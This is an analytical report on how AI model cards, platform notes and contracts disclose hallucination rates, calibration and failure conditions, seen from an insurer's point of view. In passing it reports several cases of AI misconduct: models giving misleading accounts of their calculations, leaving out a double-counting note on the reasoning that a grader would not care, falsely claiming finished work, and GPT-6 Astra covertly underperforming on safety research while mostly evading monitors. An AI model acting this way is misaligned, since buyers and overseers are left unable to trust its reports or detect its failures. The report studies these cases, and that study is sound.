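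Most of the unsupported answers concerned mathematics. Most of the mismatched ones were numbers the model had estimated or read off a figure. These are named weak areas (level 2), and an insurer could act on them by checking any amount the tool reads from a chart. But Anthropic gives no rate, and a "surprising number" out of 1.5 million attempts could be 150 or 15,000. Even a rate might not show how the finished model behaves on a customer's files, because it would describe training tasks, where a lucky guess can earn a reward.

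Opus 5 also scored almost perfectly on a test that Anthropic calls "Overconfidence". The test gives the model a command-line program that did not appear in its training, along with a faulty example from a simulated colleague, and checks whether the model consults the documentation before it runs anything. Opus 5 scored perfectly on two related tests. It noticed the flaw in every one of a set of faulty data analyses, and it reached the right conclusion in every simulated case where a careless investigator would have taken a healthy computer out of service. The right move in that last test was always to do nothing, so, as Anthropic points out, a merely hesitant model would also score well. A buyer who read only these results would think that Anthropic had solved the problem.

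Anthropic's staff and outside testers who tried the model before release, however, both complained of overconfident claims, some based on invented data, which the model later retracted. Anthropic adds that some of this feedback does not match the results of its attempts to measure such behaviour.

Anthropic then asked another of its models, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions and records. According to the review, the draft understated "quantified internal measurements" of confident claims that Opus 5 later withdrew, and this pattern seemed elevated. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, revised the draft and announced plans for new ways to measure overconfidence. The published passage on pilot use still contains no figure. Anthropic evidently had measurements that would help a buyer, and a large customer could ask for them.

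The card for Fable 5.1 came out less than six weeks later. Its table of contents lists four honesty tests: recall, pressure to lie, bias towards the model's own work, and copying of answers. None has overconfidence in its title. Anthropic may have retired the old test because Opus 5 was already close to the maximum score, but a buyer can't track overconfidence from one model to the next if the test disappears.

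Anthropic does give a rate for one related fault. When it monitored internal use of Opus 5 and earlier versions, it found that fewer than 0.01% of outputs seriously misrepresented the calculation behind an answer. In its published example, a multiple-choice question asked for a company's working capital. The model subtracted 2,400 from 5,700 and got 3,300, which wasn't among the options. It then guessed which option was in the answer key, gave a figure of about $3,600, and left out the breakdown that would have exposed the mismatch. The rate counts only cases that the monitoring software caught. A claims department would also use the model for different work than Anthropic's engineers do.

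A case closer to the insurer's tool came from an experimental method that translates a model's internal activity into short phrases. An early version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses when it found a receipt that broke two overlapping rules, so adding both charges would count the receipt twice. In its working, it planned to include both and note the overlap. The translated activity at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although nothing in the task mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. The researchers had selected records that other checks had already flagged, so the case doesn't show how often this happens. But it gives an insurer a reason to ask whether its staff can see the working, because only the working mentioned the overlap.

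Anthropic's tests for biological danger in Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, also found a calibration problem. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people used the model for demanding scientific tasks. Of 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". For example, it tended to overrate small variations on existing work. A drug company or patent office would want to know about this level 2 weak area, but few would look for it in a chapter on weapons.

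These findings show that a model's confidence doesn't always match its correctness, and some show where the mismatch occurs. But none is a calibration figure in the sense of the previous section, so they don't give an adjuster a percentage she can use.

### Supplied documents and false premises

The insurer's main concern is how often a summary misstates the file. The nearest measure in Anthropic's cards comes from an automated audit. For Opus 5, Anthropic had one model act as an investigator that could pose as a user, supply files and simulate tools. The investigator ran about 1,600 scenarios twice each. Another model scored the conversations out of 10 on each of several dozen qualities. One quality is "input hallucination", which means inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool results or earlier messages. Another is omitting facts that the user would clearly find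 important.

Opus 5 scored slightly worse than recent models on input hallucination, though within the expected noise, and improved a great deal on omissions. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs. These results are encouraging, but the insurer can't turn them into an error rate, because the judge looks for every fault in nearly every conversation, including those that give the model little chance to commit it. A model that misread one medical file in ten could still have a low average score if few scenarios contained anything like a medical file. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

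False premises matter in claims work because staff can include their own mistakes in a request. An adjuster might ask for a summary of the operation on a claimant's left knee when the surgeon operated on the right. A good tool would point out the error instead of writing about the left knee. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to an earlier Anthropic card, lists resistance to false premises among the properties Anthropic tested in Claude Mythos Preview. The Opus 5 card has no heading for this property.

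That card includes a test called MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict its own stated belief when a user or its standing instructions pressure it to. On 904 prompts, Opus 5 lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, and less often than the other models in the comparison. The adjuster in the wrong-knee example puts no such pressure on the model, so a good MASK score is only indirect reassurance for her.

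Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 goes along with standing instructions to assert something false more often than recent Claude models do, if the falsehood seems to do little harm. Integrators write those instructions, so a vendor's line such as "always assure customers that their claim is on schedule" could produce false statements that the developer's average would not predict, and the insurer may never see the line.

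### False reports of finished work

The Fable 5 card reportedly contains the clearest figure on this question. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a reading of the 319-page document by the consultancy Digital Applied, gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. That would be a fourteenfold improvement, though roughly one summary in 22 would still be dishonest. Test design matters here as much as it does for recall, and Smyth and colleagues found a much higher rate of false claims in their file-review test. The two tests used different tasks and models, so neither figure predicts how often a claims-processing agent will report a payment it never sent.

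In its later cards, Anthropic mostly compares new models with older ones. It reports that Fable 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task, and that Opus 5 discloses its bad or lazy work more readily than older models, though Anthropic notes that these admissions can be overdramatic. Outside testers also found that Opus 5 sometimes did less than they had asked.

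The review by Mythos 5 found that when Opus 5 directs other AI agents, it can pass their claims on to the user without verifying them. Anthropic had not covered this in the draft, and plans to include such arrangements in future assessments. Vendors increasingly split work among agents this way. One agent might read medical records while another reads invoices. If the first invents a diagnosis, the directing agent may repeat it in the final summary.

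For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work. Its monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour, meaning actions at odds with what the user or developer wants, roughly half as often as they flagged its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison covers other faults as well as false reports. Without the number of flags, a buyer can't tell whether such behaviour occurred in one task in ten or one in ten thousand.

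### When not to rely on the model

For high-risk uses, the Opus 5 card refers readers to Anthropic's usage policy. A separate Anthropic guide for programmers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, has practical instructions for cases where the model stops before the work is done. The manager who signs the contract probably won't read that guide, though an integrator may well do so.

Google's 3.7 Flash card describes the model as "well-suited for users, developers, and enterprises" and lists uses such as coding and complex video reasoning. Google DeepMind again refers to an earlier card for acceptable uses of the 3.8 version. By contrast, Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed the original model card, expected developers to name uses that a model was unfit for.

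The table rates the answers by specificity. A statement that a model does better or worse than its predecessor counts as level 1 because it gives no rate or condition. The Fable 5.1 ratings apply to the executive summary, the part a purchasing team is most likely to read.

| Question | Card | Answer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory | Anthropic, Opus 5 | Shares of right, wrong and abstained on a 41-topic test | 3 |
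| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | More right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5 | 1 |
| | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 (from Aigazine) | Major error in 5.8% of responses to ChatGPT-style prompts | 3 |
| | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.8 Flash | May hallucinate; knowledge of some domains may end in January 2025 | 1, nearly 2 |
| Supplied documents | Anthropic, Opus 5 | Misstates inputs about as much as older models | 1 |
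| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Misstates inputs less than older models | 1 |
| False premises | Anthropic, Opus 5 | Rate of contradicting its own belief under pressure | 3, for a related fault |
| False reports of finished work | Anthropic, Fable 5 (from Digital Applied) | 4.6% of code summaries dishonest | 3 |
| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Fewer false claims of completion than older models | 1 |
| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | About half as many serious flags, for all kinds of misbehaviour, as GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 |
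| Calibration | Anthropic, Opus 5 | Unsupported confidence, mostly in mathematics | 2 |
| | Anthropic, Fable 5.2 (from Mowshowitz) | Overrates how new an idea is | 2 |
| When not to rely on it | Anthropic, Opus 5 | Refers to the usage policy | None |
| | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Refers to an earlier card | None |

No entry reaches level 4. The level 3 entries are mostly for questions that already have a public test, such as recall. Supplied documents matter most to the insurer, and no entry for them is above level 1.

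### Averages and conditions

A buyer would like each rate broken down by subject, language and input length. The recall test in the Opus 5 card covers 41 topics, including law and health, but Anthropic publishes one set of totals for all of them. It could calculate scores by topic from the same test, and adding them would lengthen the card by little more than a page.

The Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 cards both include the sentence "Output quality varies by language." This is a level 1 warning because it doesn't name any languages. Both cards also report scores on multilingual tests, which show an insurer in Lisbon or Warsaw how well the model does on exam-style questions in several languages, but not how often a summary of a Polish hospital record will contain an invented fact.

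The chapters on long inputs in both cards contain a single test, ProgramBench. The cards also report separate results for health work, legal work, and questions about office documents. These results are valuable, since a model that fails half of a set of legal tasks isn't ready to work alone, but they only measure how often the model succeeds. If a model completes 80% of legal tasks, a buyer still doesn't know whether, in the other 20%, it said it could not find the clause or confidently misquoted it.

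Whether a model fails can also depend on the setting, and a test is an unusual setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 before release, and Anthropic prints its findings in full. When the institute showed the model pairs of records and asked which came from a test, it was right 95% of the time, up from 86% for Opus 4.8. The institute therefore could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests would carry over to real use. Those tests concerned sabotage of safety research, and there is no reason to think that a model would summarise an invoice differently because it had recognised a test. The finding matters more for honesty results, because a model might behave better when it detects a test.

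### What fills the pages

Anthropic's tables of contents make it possible to count the pages on each subject.

| Pages on | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks and cyberattacks | 39 | 45 |
| Harmful requests, bias and attacks on agents | 27 | 31 |
| Alignment, apart from the honesty chapter | 35 | 44 |
| Honesty and hallucinations | 6 | 5 |
| The model's own welfare | 29 | 27 |
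| Capabilities | 43 | 40 |

The honesty chapter takes up about 3% of each card, compared with about a fifth for the chapters on catastrophic risks and cyberattacks. Page counts exaggerate the imbalance, because the alignment chapters also contain evidence about confident errors, including the review of training records, though buyers have to know to look there.

Anthropic's system card explains why the company reports on catastrophic risk. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about extreme risks, Anthropic has committed to test its models against catastrophic risk thresholds and publish the findings. The system card for each release explains, among other things, whether the new model changes the company's overall assessment of risk. The card also cites rules on severe risks in California and the European Union that Anthropic must satisfy. OpenAI also devotes part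 of its Astra card to misalignment and the monitoring it has put in place.

There are good reasons for this emphasis. If a model helped somebody make a biological weapon, the victims would be people who had no say in buying or using it. An insurer can test a claims tool on 500 of its own files, but it can't and shouldn't test whether the model would help a terrorist. A developer also can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so an error rate on invented insurance claims might mislead an insurer whose files look different.

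The argument explains why the risk chapters are long, but it doesn't justify leaving out reliability figures that the developer already has. Anthropic had measurements of confident claims that Opus 5 later retracted, and presumably had scores for all 41 recall topics. Publishing them would not reduce its work on weapons risks. The objection about unforeseen uses is also weaker if the developer describes its test, because a buyer can then allow for differences between the test files and its own, which it can't do with only a warning that quality varies.

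Commercial interest may play some part too. A developer that publishes a 9% error rate on scanned records risks looking worse than a competitor that publishes no error rate. But Anthropic put the unflattering finding about overconfidence in the executive summary of the Opus 5 card, which is some evidence that commercial interest isn't the only reason.

### Conditions found after release

Cards can change after publication. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It also corrected the reported effort setting (how much work the model does on a task) at which Fable 5 had done best on one test. A buyer that relies on a card should keep a dated copy and check for later versions.

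Some failures come to light only in use. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the user. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, OpenAI compared matched coding tasks that differed in stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as research to make models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

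The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. A refusal would have been a kind of abstention, and the researcher could have done the work another way. The UK AI Security Institute had looked for such refusals in Opus 5 and found partial ones in 11.1% of its safety research tasks. Poor work that looks like an honest attempt is harder to deal with. Astra failed most of the items under either description, so no single failure would have seemed suspicious, and only the matched comparison revealed the pattern.

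OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this misbehaviour. That makes the launch figures less reassuring, because a model can draw half as many flags as its predecessor either by misbehaving less or by misbehaving in ways that monitors don't catch. OpenAI had already disclosed in the Astra card that the model's "monitorability", or how easily others can detect its misbehaviour, was lower than Sol's.

The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not found the exact cause. Few insurers conduct AI safety research, so this particular gap will seldom affect them. But it depended on the purpose the user gave for the work, so a breakdown by subject, language or length would not have revealed it. To run a similar comparison, an insurer could submit the same file twice, once as a routine claim and once as a suspected fraud, and check whether the summary changes.

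## What audits of AI documentation have found

Several research groups have checked AI documentation against fixed lists of topics, covering many developers beyond Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They found that developers publish much more about what their models can do than about how the models fail. However, a developer can score well in one of these audits without publishing an error rate or naming a failure condition.

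### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford and three other American universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies rather than single documents. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its tests, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

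The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write their own reports. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two team members then scored every indicator separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct their reports or disclose more, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. A score therefore depends partly on how much work a company puts into the process. The reports that companies wrote scored about twice as high as the ones the researchers compiled, although companies that decline to write a report may also disclose less in general.

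The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, but the two figures come from different checklists. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several became stricter. For instance, companies no longer earn a point for saying vaguely that a model can generate text, and must now list the abilities they specifically trained it for. The group of companies also changed, but seven of the nine that appear in both editions scored lower, and some withdrew information. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Disclosure probably declined, but it is unclear by how much.

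The scores also describe models that are now old, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. In late July 2026, the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still presented the December 2025 edition as the current one. (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

### Limitations, risk tests and outside checks

Earlier editions had separate indicators for a model's limitations, but in 2025 Wan and colleagues merged these into the risk indicators. The table shows how many companies earned the point for each disclosure related to failure, with the equivalent figures for capabilities where they exist.

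| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of its risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| The parties it contracted to assess risk | 5 |
| Outside assessments before release, and their terms | 2 |
| Results of its capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
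| Overlap between its training data and its capability tests | 0 |

(The figure of two for outside assessments follows from the companies' totals in the risk category. The two are IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses.)

Three times as many companies published capability results as risk results. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help an injured customer sue.

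The zero in the last row matters to buyers because a model may have memorized the answers to test questions that were in its training data. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 200 of which were in the training data, and the model answers all 200 correctly. If it gets 80 of the other 800 wrong, the published error rate is 8%, but the rate on unfamiliar questions is 10%. Nearly all of a buyer's own files will be unfamiliar to the model.

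Only IBM released what outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Developers can have good reasons to withhold this material. In comments in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic said it keeps some tests private because their contents could be dangerous and because published questions might end up in training data. The second reason also applies to tests for confident errors. A private test stays useful for longer, but buyers have to trust the developer's account of it.

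Anthropic also named several outside organisations that had tested Claude 4 before release, including the UK AI Security Institute. It earned no point for this because it had not disclosed the terms, such as who controlled publication of the results. Under the same rule, a company earns the point if it declares that no outsider tested its model. A buyer who wants independent evidence therefore has to read the company's report as well as its score. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) had already criticised the first edition's approach more broadly, and Lambert argued that the index defined transparency in a way that suits technology companies.

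None of Stanford CRFM's risk indicators requires a company to report an error rate. The scoring rule for the list of risks mentions limitations and poor calibration as possible sources of risk, but its sample answer lists only misinformation, harassment, cybersecurity, bioweapons design and the exposure of personal information. A company could copy that list and earn the point without naming any task that its model does badly.

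The rule for test results is stricter, because it requires "precise quantifications". But a company has to measure only most of the risks on its own list, so one that listed hallucinations among five risks and measured the other four would pass. IBM, which earned all five risk points, reported scores for seven kinds of harm, such as violence and substance abuse, none of which is a rate of wrong answers. IBM's figures are also labeled Granite 3.0, although the Index assessed Granite 3.3.

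### Companies that sell to businesses

The four companies that Wan and colleagues class as business-focused averaged 68 points. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged 22.5. (The paper gives two totals each for Anthropic and Meta. These averages use 46 and 31, the pair that fits its overall average.)

Business-focused companies have their widest lead on transparency about what goes into a model, where they earned about five times as many points as the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm building on another company's model wants to know more about it because the firm takes on the model's risks. But one company declined to take part because it considered this type of transparency inappropriate for enterprise-focused companies.

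The result also rests on only four companies. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, but Amazon scored 39, below the overall average. All four wrote their own reports, which tends to raise scores. Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and averaged about 36, so self-reporting doesn't explain the whole gap. The classification is rough too, because it depends on whether a company offers a mobile app as well as direct access for programmers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to many businesses but have apps, so they count as mixed.

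Information about training data can hint at where a model is weak. One indicator requires developers to disclose the share of each language that makes up at least 1% of the training text. An insurer in Warsaw that found Polish missing from such a list would have reason to test Polish files first, though it still wouldn't know the error rate. Such detail is uncommon even among business-focused companies. AI21 Labs, for example, earned none of the five points for describing the size and make-up of its training data.

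Selling to businesses makes less difference to scores on the risk indicators. Writer's total score is about twice OpenAI's, but Writer earned two of the five risk points and OpenAI earned three. An insurer that chose between them by total score would mostly be comparing their disclosures about data, computing power and usage.

### The AI Transparency Atlas

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) audited 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and labelled each topic "detailed", "mentioned only" or "absent". It follows a study by Liang and colleagues (2024), who analysed 32,000 model cards and found Hugging Face representative of wider documentation practice.

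More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing requirements. About 60% covered uses the model is unsuitable for. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in any depth, so a typical entry probably resembles a level 1 warning.

The information was also hard to find. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage. A buyer who searches a card for the word "limitations" may therefore miss a section that covers them under another name.

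Mamirov and colleagues then built an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models on a 100-point scale. It searches for public documents on each topic, and three language models vote on whether the coverage is detailed, superficial or missing. Scoring all 50 cost less than $3. The developers of the most advanced models did best. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most others fell below 60%.

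Disclosure about hallucinations is worth four of the 100 points a model can score. Together, the 50 models lost 124 of the 200 points available for it, or 62%. The scoring table has no row for limitations in general or for calibration, so a developer that published nothing about hallucinations could still score 96.

xAI's result shows how much depends on the checklist. It scored about 80% here and 14 out of 100 in the Index, where it tied for last place. The Atlas gives 45 of its 100 points to dangerous capabilities and safety tests, whereas a third of the Index concerns what goes into a model. The two audits also looked at different versions of xAI's model, Grok. A vendor that advertises a "transparency score" could choose whichever suits it.

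The automated scores need checking as well. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison between their system and human scorers. Wan and colleagues did compare human researchers with the AI agent that helped them gather information. For an average company, the agent found more information than the researchers on 13 indicators and less on eight, but experts had to remove passages it returned that only looked relevant. Without that review, a system might give credit for a passage that mentions hallucinations but contains no result.

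### What ordinary model cards omit

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares what model cards contain with what experts think they should contain. The researchers drew 43 requirements from sources that included 26 ethical guidelines and three documentation templates, then checked ten Hugging Face cards against those requirements. They picked five cards at random from 22 that earlier studies had praised, and five from the site's 30 most popular models at the start of 2025.

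Almost all the cards described the model's intended uses. Fewer discussed its limitations or the uses to avoid. One card ruled out fact-checking, and another warned against letting the model make decisions on its own. No card described the trade-offs its developers had made. Only the praised cards advised users how to reduce risks, for example by adapting the model to their task.

One of the 43 requirements is that developers explain the factors that influence a model's accuracy, which comes close to requiring them to disclose the conditions under which it fails. The original model card template by Mitchell and colleagues has a section for these factors, but Puhlfürß and colleagues found that such explanations seem scarce in practice and are generally brief where they exist. Developers who publish model cards appear to largely leave out the information a buyer would need to know when to expect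 errors.

Ten cards are too few to support a percentage, and one researcher did most of the coding in each round. The cards also describe models that anyone can download, while many commercial products run on closed models. But other researchers had singled out half the cards as good, so a random sample might well have looked worse.

### Which audits would detect a missing failure condition

Suppose the developer of the insurer's claims tool published either the level 1 sentence from the specificity scale (a general warning) or the level 3 sentence (a measured error rate on handwritten records). Under their rules, the auditors would probably judge the two sentences as follows.

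| Audit item | General warning | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Index: list of risks | Counts as one risk on the list | Counts as one risk on the list |
| Index: risk test results | No credit | Counts, but the company could earn the point without it |
| Atlas: hallucinations | Mentioned | Detailed |
| *Model Cards Revisited*: factors that influence accuracy | Absent | Present |

The Atlas would distinguish between the two sentences, but its "detailed" label covers any specific and useful information. A single hallucination rate, averaged over every kind of document, might qualify even if the vendor lists no failure conditions. Only the item on factors in *Model Cards Revisited* is aimed at failure conditions, and it would identify a card that lists none.

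Even with that item, an auditor would not notice when a card names one condition and leaves out another. If the developer warned about Polish records but not handwriting, the auditor would mark the item as present. The auditor has only the document and a checklist, so somebody has to test the tool on handwriting to discover that the warning is incomplete. For the same reason, an audit of GPT-6 Astra's launch documents could not have revealed its poorer work on safety research, which OpenAI reported only in November.

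## What reaches the buyer through products, resellers and contracts

Each company between the developer and the buyer writes its own customer documents, which can leave out error rates the developer has published.

This happened to OpenAI's finding that 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses contained a major error. ServiceNow makes software that companies use to manage IT support and customer service. It gets GPT-5.2 from Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, and offers it to its customers. An insurer that summarises complaints with ServiceNow's software therefore has two companies between it and OpenAI.

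Microsoft gives no error rates in its transparency note on OpenAI's models. For more detail on the limits of reasoning models, it refers readers to several OpenAI system cards, the newest of which is for GPT-5. That card predates GPT-5.2, so it doesn't include the 5.8% figure.

ServiceNow's own card covers 11 outside models, all offered "as-is". The entry for GPT-5.2 lists the provider and uses such as summarization and "autonomous decision-making processes", but no limitations. Its link to OpenAI's system card leads to the launch announcement instead. ServiceNow describes the uses of six models in identical words except for the model's name, so those descriptions can't help a buyer choose among them.

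ServiceNow discloses more about a model it adapted itself. In its card for a 2024 text model built on Mixtral, a freely downloadable model, ServiceNow warns that summaries may be inaccurate or "omit key information". This is only a level 1 warning, but it does tell buyers to watch for omissions. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, likewise publishes model cards for the models it built. Its privacy FAQ for Agentforce, a product for building AI agents, names OpenAI as an outside supplier. Buyers therefore get the vendor's own account of its small in-house models, but often only a link for the large models that write the text.

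### What the cloud platforms disclose

The platforms' documents contain more about failure conditions than ServiceNow's card does. Microsoft states that "Languages other than English will experience worse performance" and that the models lack information about events after their training date. It also warns that responses may misrepresent a trusted source even when the model has been given that source. These are mostly level 2 statements, but one note covers everything from GPT-3 to the GPT-5 series, so a buyer can't tell whether the newest model handles Polish better or worse than the previous one.

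Microsoft also gives advice on use, which most developers' cards lack. It tells customers to avoid uses that could affect a person's access to services such as insurance, or the terms on which they get them, and adds that meaningful human review can reduce the risk. A claims tool could easily fall under this advice. But Microsoft addresses the note to its own customers, who in this case are integrators. It invites them to share the note with their product's users but doesn't require them to.

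In the note, Microsoft warns that GPT-5.4 has a higher risk than earlier versions of producing explicit content, and of producing harmful content when it summarises. The warning covers only offensive text, and Microsoft gives no rate, but it shows that a platform can tell customers when a new model is worse at a particular task.

*Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025) is a service card from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for a model that Amazon developed. In it, AWS describes confident errors almost exactly, warning that the model may write fluently with "a degree of confidence that is unwarranted". The model supports more than 200 languages, but AWS has optimised it for only 15 and advises customers to check its work carefully in the others. Polish isn't among the 15, so this advice applies to an insurer in Warsaw that uses the model in Polish.

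AWS also publishes rates, but for other kinds of failure. The model responded safely to more than 98% of 6,400 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and to 95.8% of 1,400 prompts designed to provoke biased ones. These are level 3 disclosures. For factual accuracy, AWS reports only that its Nova models "perform well, given the intrinsic limitations" of the technology. It also describes a consistency test in which the model gets credit only if it answers every reworded version of a question correctly, but it doesn't publish the score.

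Google Cloud lists "model overconfidence" as a possible result of edge cases, which it defines as rare situations that the training data doesn't represent well. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models err more on facts that seldom appear in their training text. But an adjuster can't apply this warning, because nobody outside Google can tell which claims are rare in that data. Google Cloud's other warnings are easier to use. They cover highly specialised topics, languages other than English and, in its guide for programmers, inputs with an unusual or complex structure, which many claim files have.

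| Document | What it covers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI models | Weaker outside English and on recent events | 2 |
| AWS, Nova 2 Lite | Unwarranted confidence; less dependable outside 15 languages | 2 |
| Google Cloud, Gemini products | Overconfidence in rare cases; weaker on specialised topics and outside English | 2 |
| ServiceNow, own text model | Inaccurate or incomplete summaries | 1 |
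| ServiceNow, 11 outside models | Links to developers' pages | None |

Google Cloud tells customers more about when Gemini fails than Google DeepMind does in its recent model cards for Flash models. The platforms add plain descriptions of weak areas but omit the developers' measured error rates.

### Why the product may not behave like the model

The 5.8% figure came from OpenAI's test, so it would not have described ServiceNow's product even if the insurer had received it. An integrator changes a model's behaviour without retraining it, first of all through the standing instructions it gives the model. A one-sentence instruction from Epoch AI nearly eliminated abstentions on SimpleQA Verified, and AWS warns that small changes in wording, or even in the order of examples, can change what the model writes.

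Many products also use document retrieval, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and gives the model only those. Suppose a claim file has 300 pages and the tool retrieves the ten that best match the adjuster's question. If the patient's allergy is on any other page, the model never receives it, and the summary can be faithful to the ten pages and still omit the allergy. Microsoft lets integrators choose how many documents to retrieve and how strictly to limit answers to them, so two products built on the same model can have different error rates.

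Filters can remove material too. AWS runs one filter on the customer's prompt and another on the model's response. Microsoft gives the example of an image tool whose filter treats the word "gay" as potentially harmful and blocks legitimate pictures. A claims tool's filter could similarly block a police report of a violent assault.

The product may also hide evidence that would help a reviewer. When Opus 5 double-counted a receipt, it mentioned the overlap only in its reasoning. AWS replaces Nova 2 Lite's reasoning with "[REDACTED]", though it still charges for it, and advises customers who need the reasoning for audits to consider this limitation carefully. An insurer using Nova 2 Lite could not have found a note like that.

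Finally, the model may change. Some ServiceNow features use OpenAI's models instead of ServiceNow's, so *Now LLM Service updates* directs administrators to a column in their console that shows which model each feature uses. ServiceNow also lets administrators switch models, and it lists the version of its default model as "Latest update for your instance". The insurer might test a tool in March and be using a different model by June.

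Platforms differ in how much notice they give. AWS promises to notify customers of new versions of Nova 2 Lite and give them time to migrate. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promises notice of an update only if it "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. An update that makes a model answer more questions, and get more of them wrong, might not count as reducing functionality.

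### When another model answers

One product name can cover two models, as Claude Fable 5 shows. Anthropic released it in June 2026 with classifiers, programs that screen each prompt for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's own apps sent such prompts to the older and less capable Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Programmers who connected their own software to the model got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback.

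The reported frequency of fallbacks depends on what is counted. Artificial Analysis recorded them in about 8% of its index tasks, mostly on science questions. The rate was 9% on AA-Omniscience but only 2% on a set of office-type work tasks. Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. For the later Fable 5.1, which can fall back to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, Artificial Analysis reported that the substitutes wrote about 4% of the output. That figure measures text rather than tasks or sessions, so it doesn't show whether fallbacks became rarer.

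The effect on one subject can be far larger than any of these averages. Vals AI, another testing firm, scored Fable 5 twice, once with the fallback to the older Opus 4.8 and once counting every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 accounts for the 37.6-point difference, or about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 on that test.

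The 2% figure for office work is probably the better guide for most insurance claims, which have nothing to do with graduate science. But a claim for chemical exposure might well trigger the classifiers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 1,000 files go to the older model, and that it makes a serious error in 5% of summaries, compared with 2% for the newer model. The insurer would get 4 errors in the 80 files and about 18 in the other 920. The overall rate would be 2.2%, close to the 2% it expected from the newer model's card, but the exposure claims would have two and a half times the error rate of the rest.

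The older model isn't necessarily worse at everything, since Opus 4.8 abstains more readily on recall questions than even the later Opus 5. A fallback answer is also often more useful than a refusal. But the adjuster can't tell a fallback answer from any other unless the integrator shows her the log entry, so she doesn't get the cue to read the file herself that a refusal would have given her.

A buyer can't assume that the same rules apply to the next model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 answers biology and chemistry questions itself. Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, which could change the mix of models behind a product without a new release. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 customers pay for rerouted requests, so buyers may not be able to detect the switch from their bills.

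### What the contracts promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must decide whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. The customer also accepts that factual claims "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". Anthropic provides the service "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate or complete. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists the effective date of these terms as June 2025.

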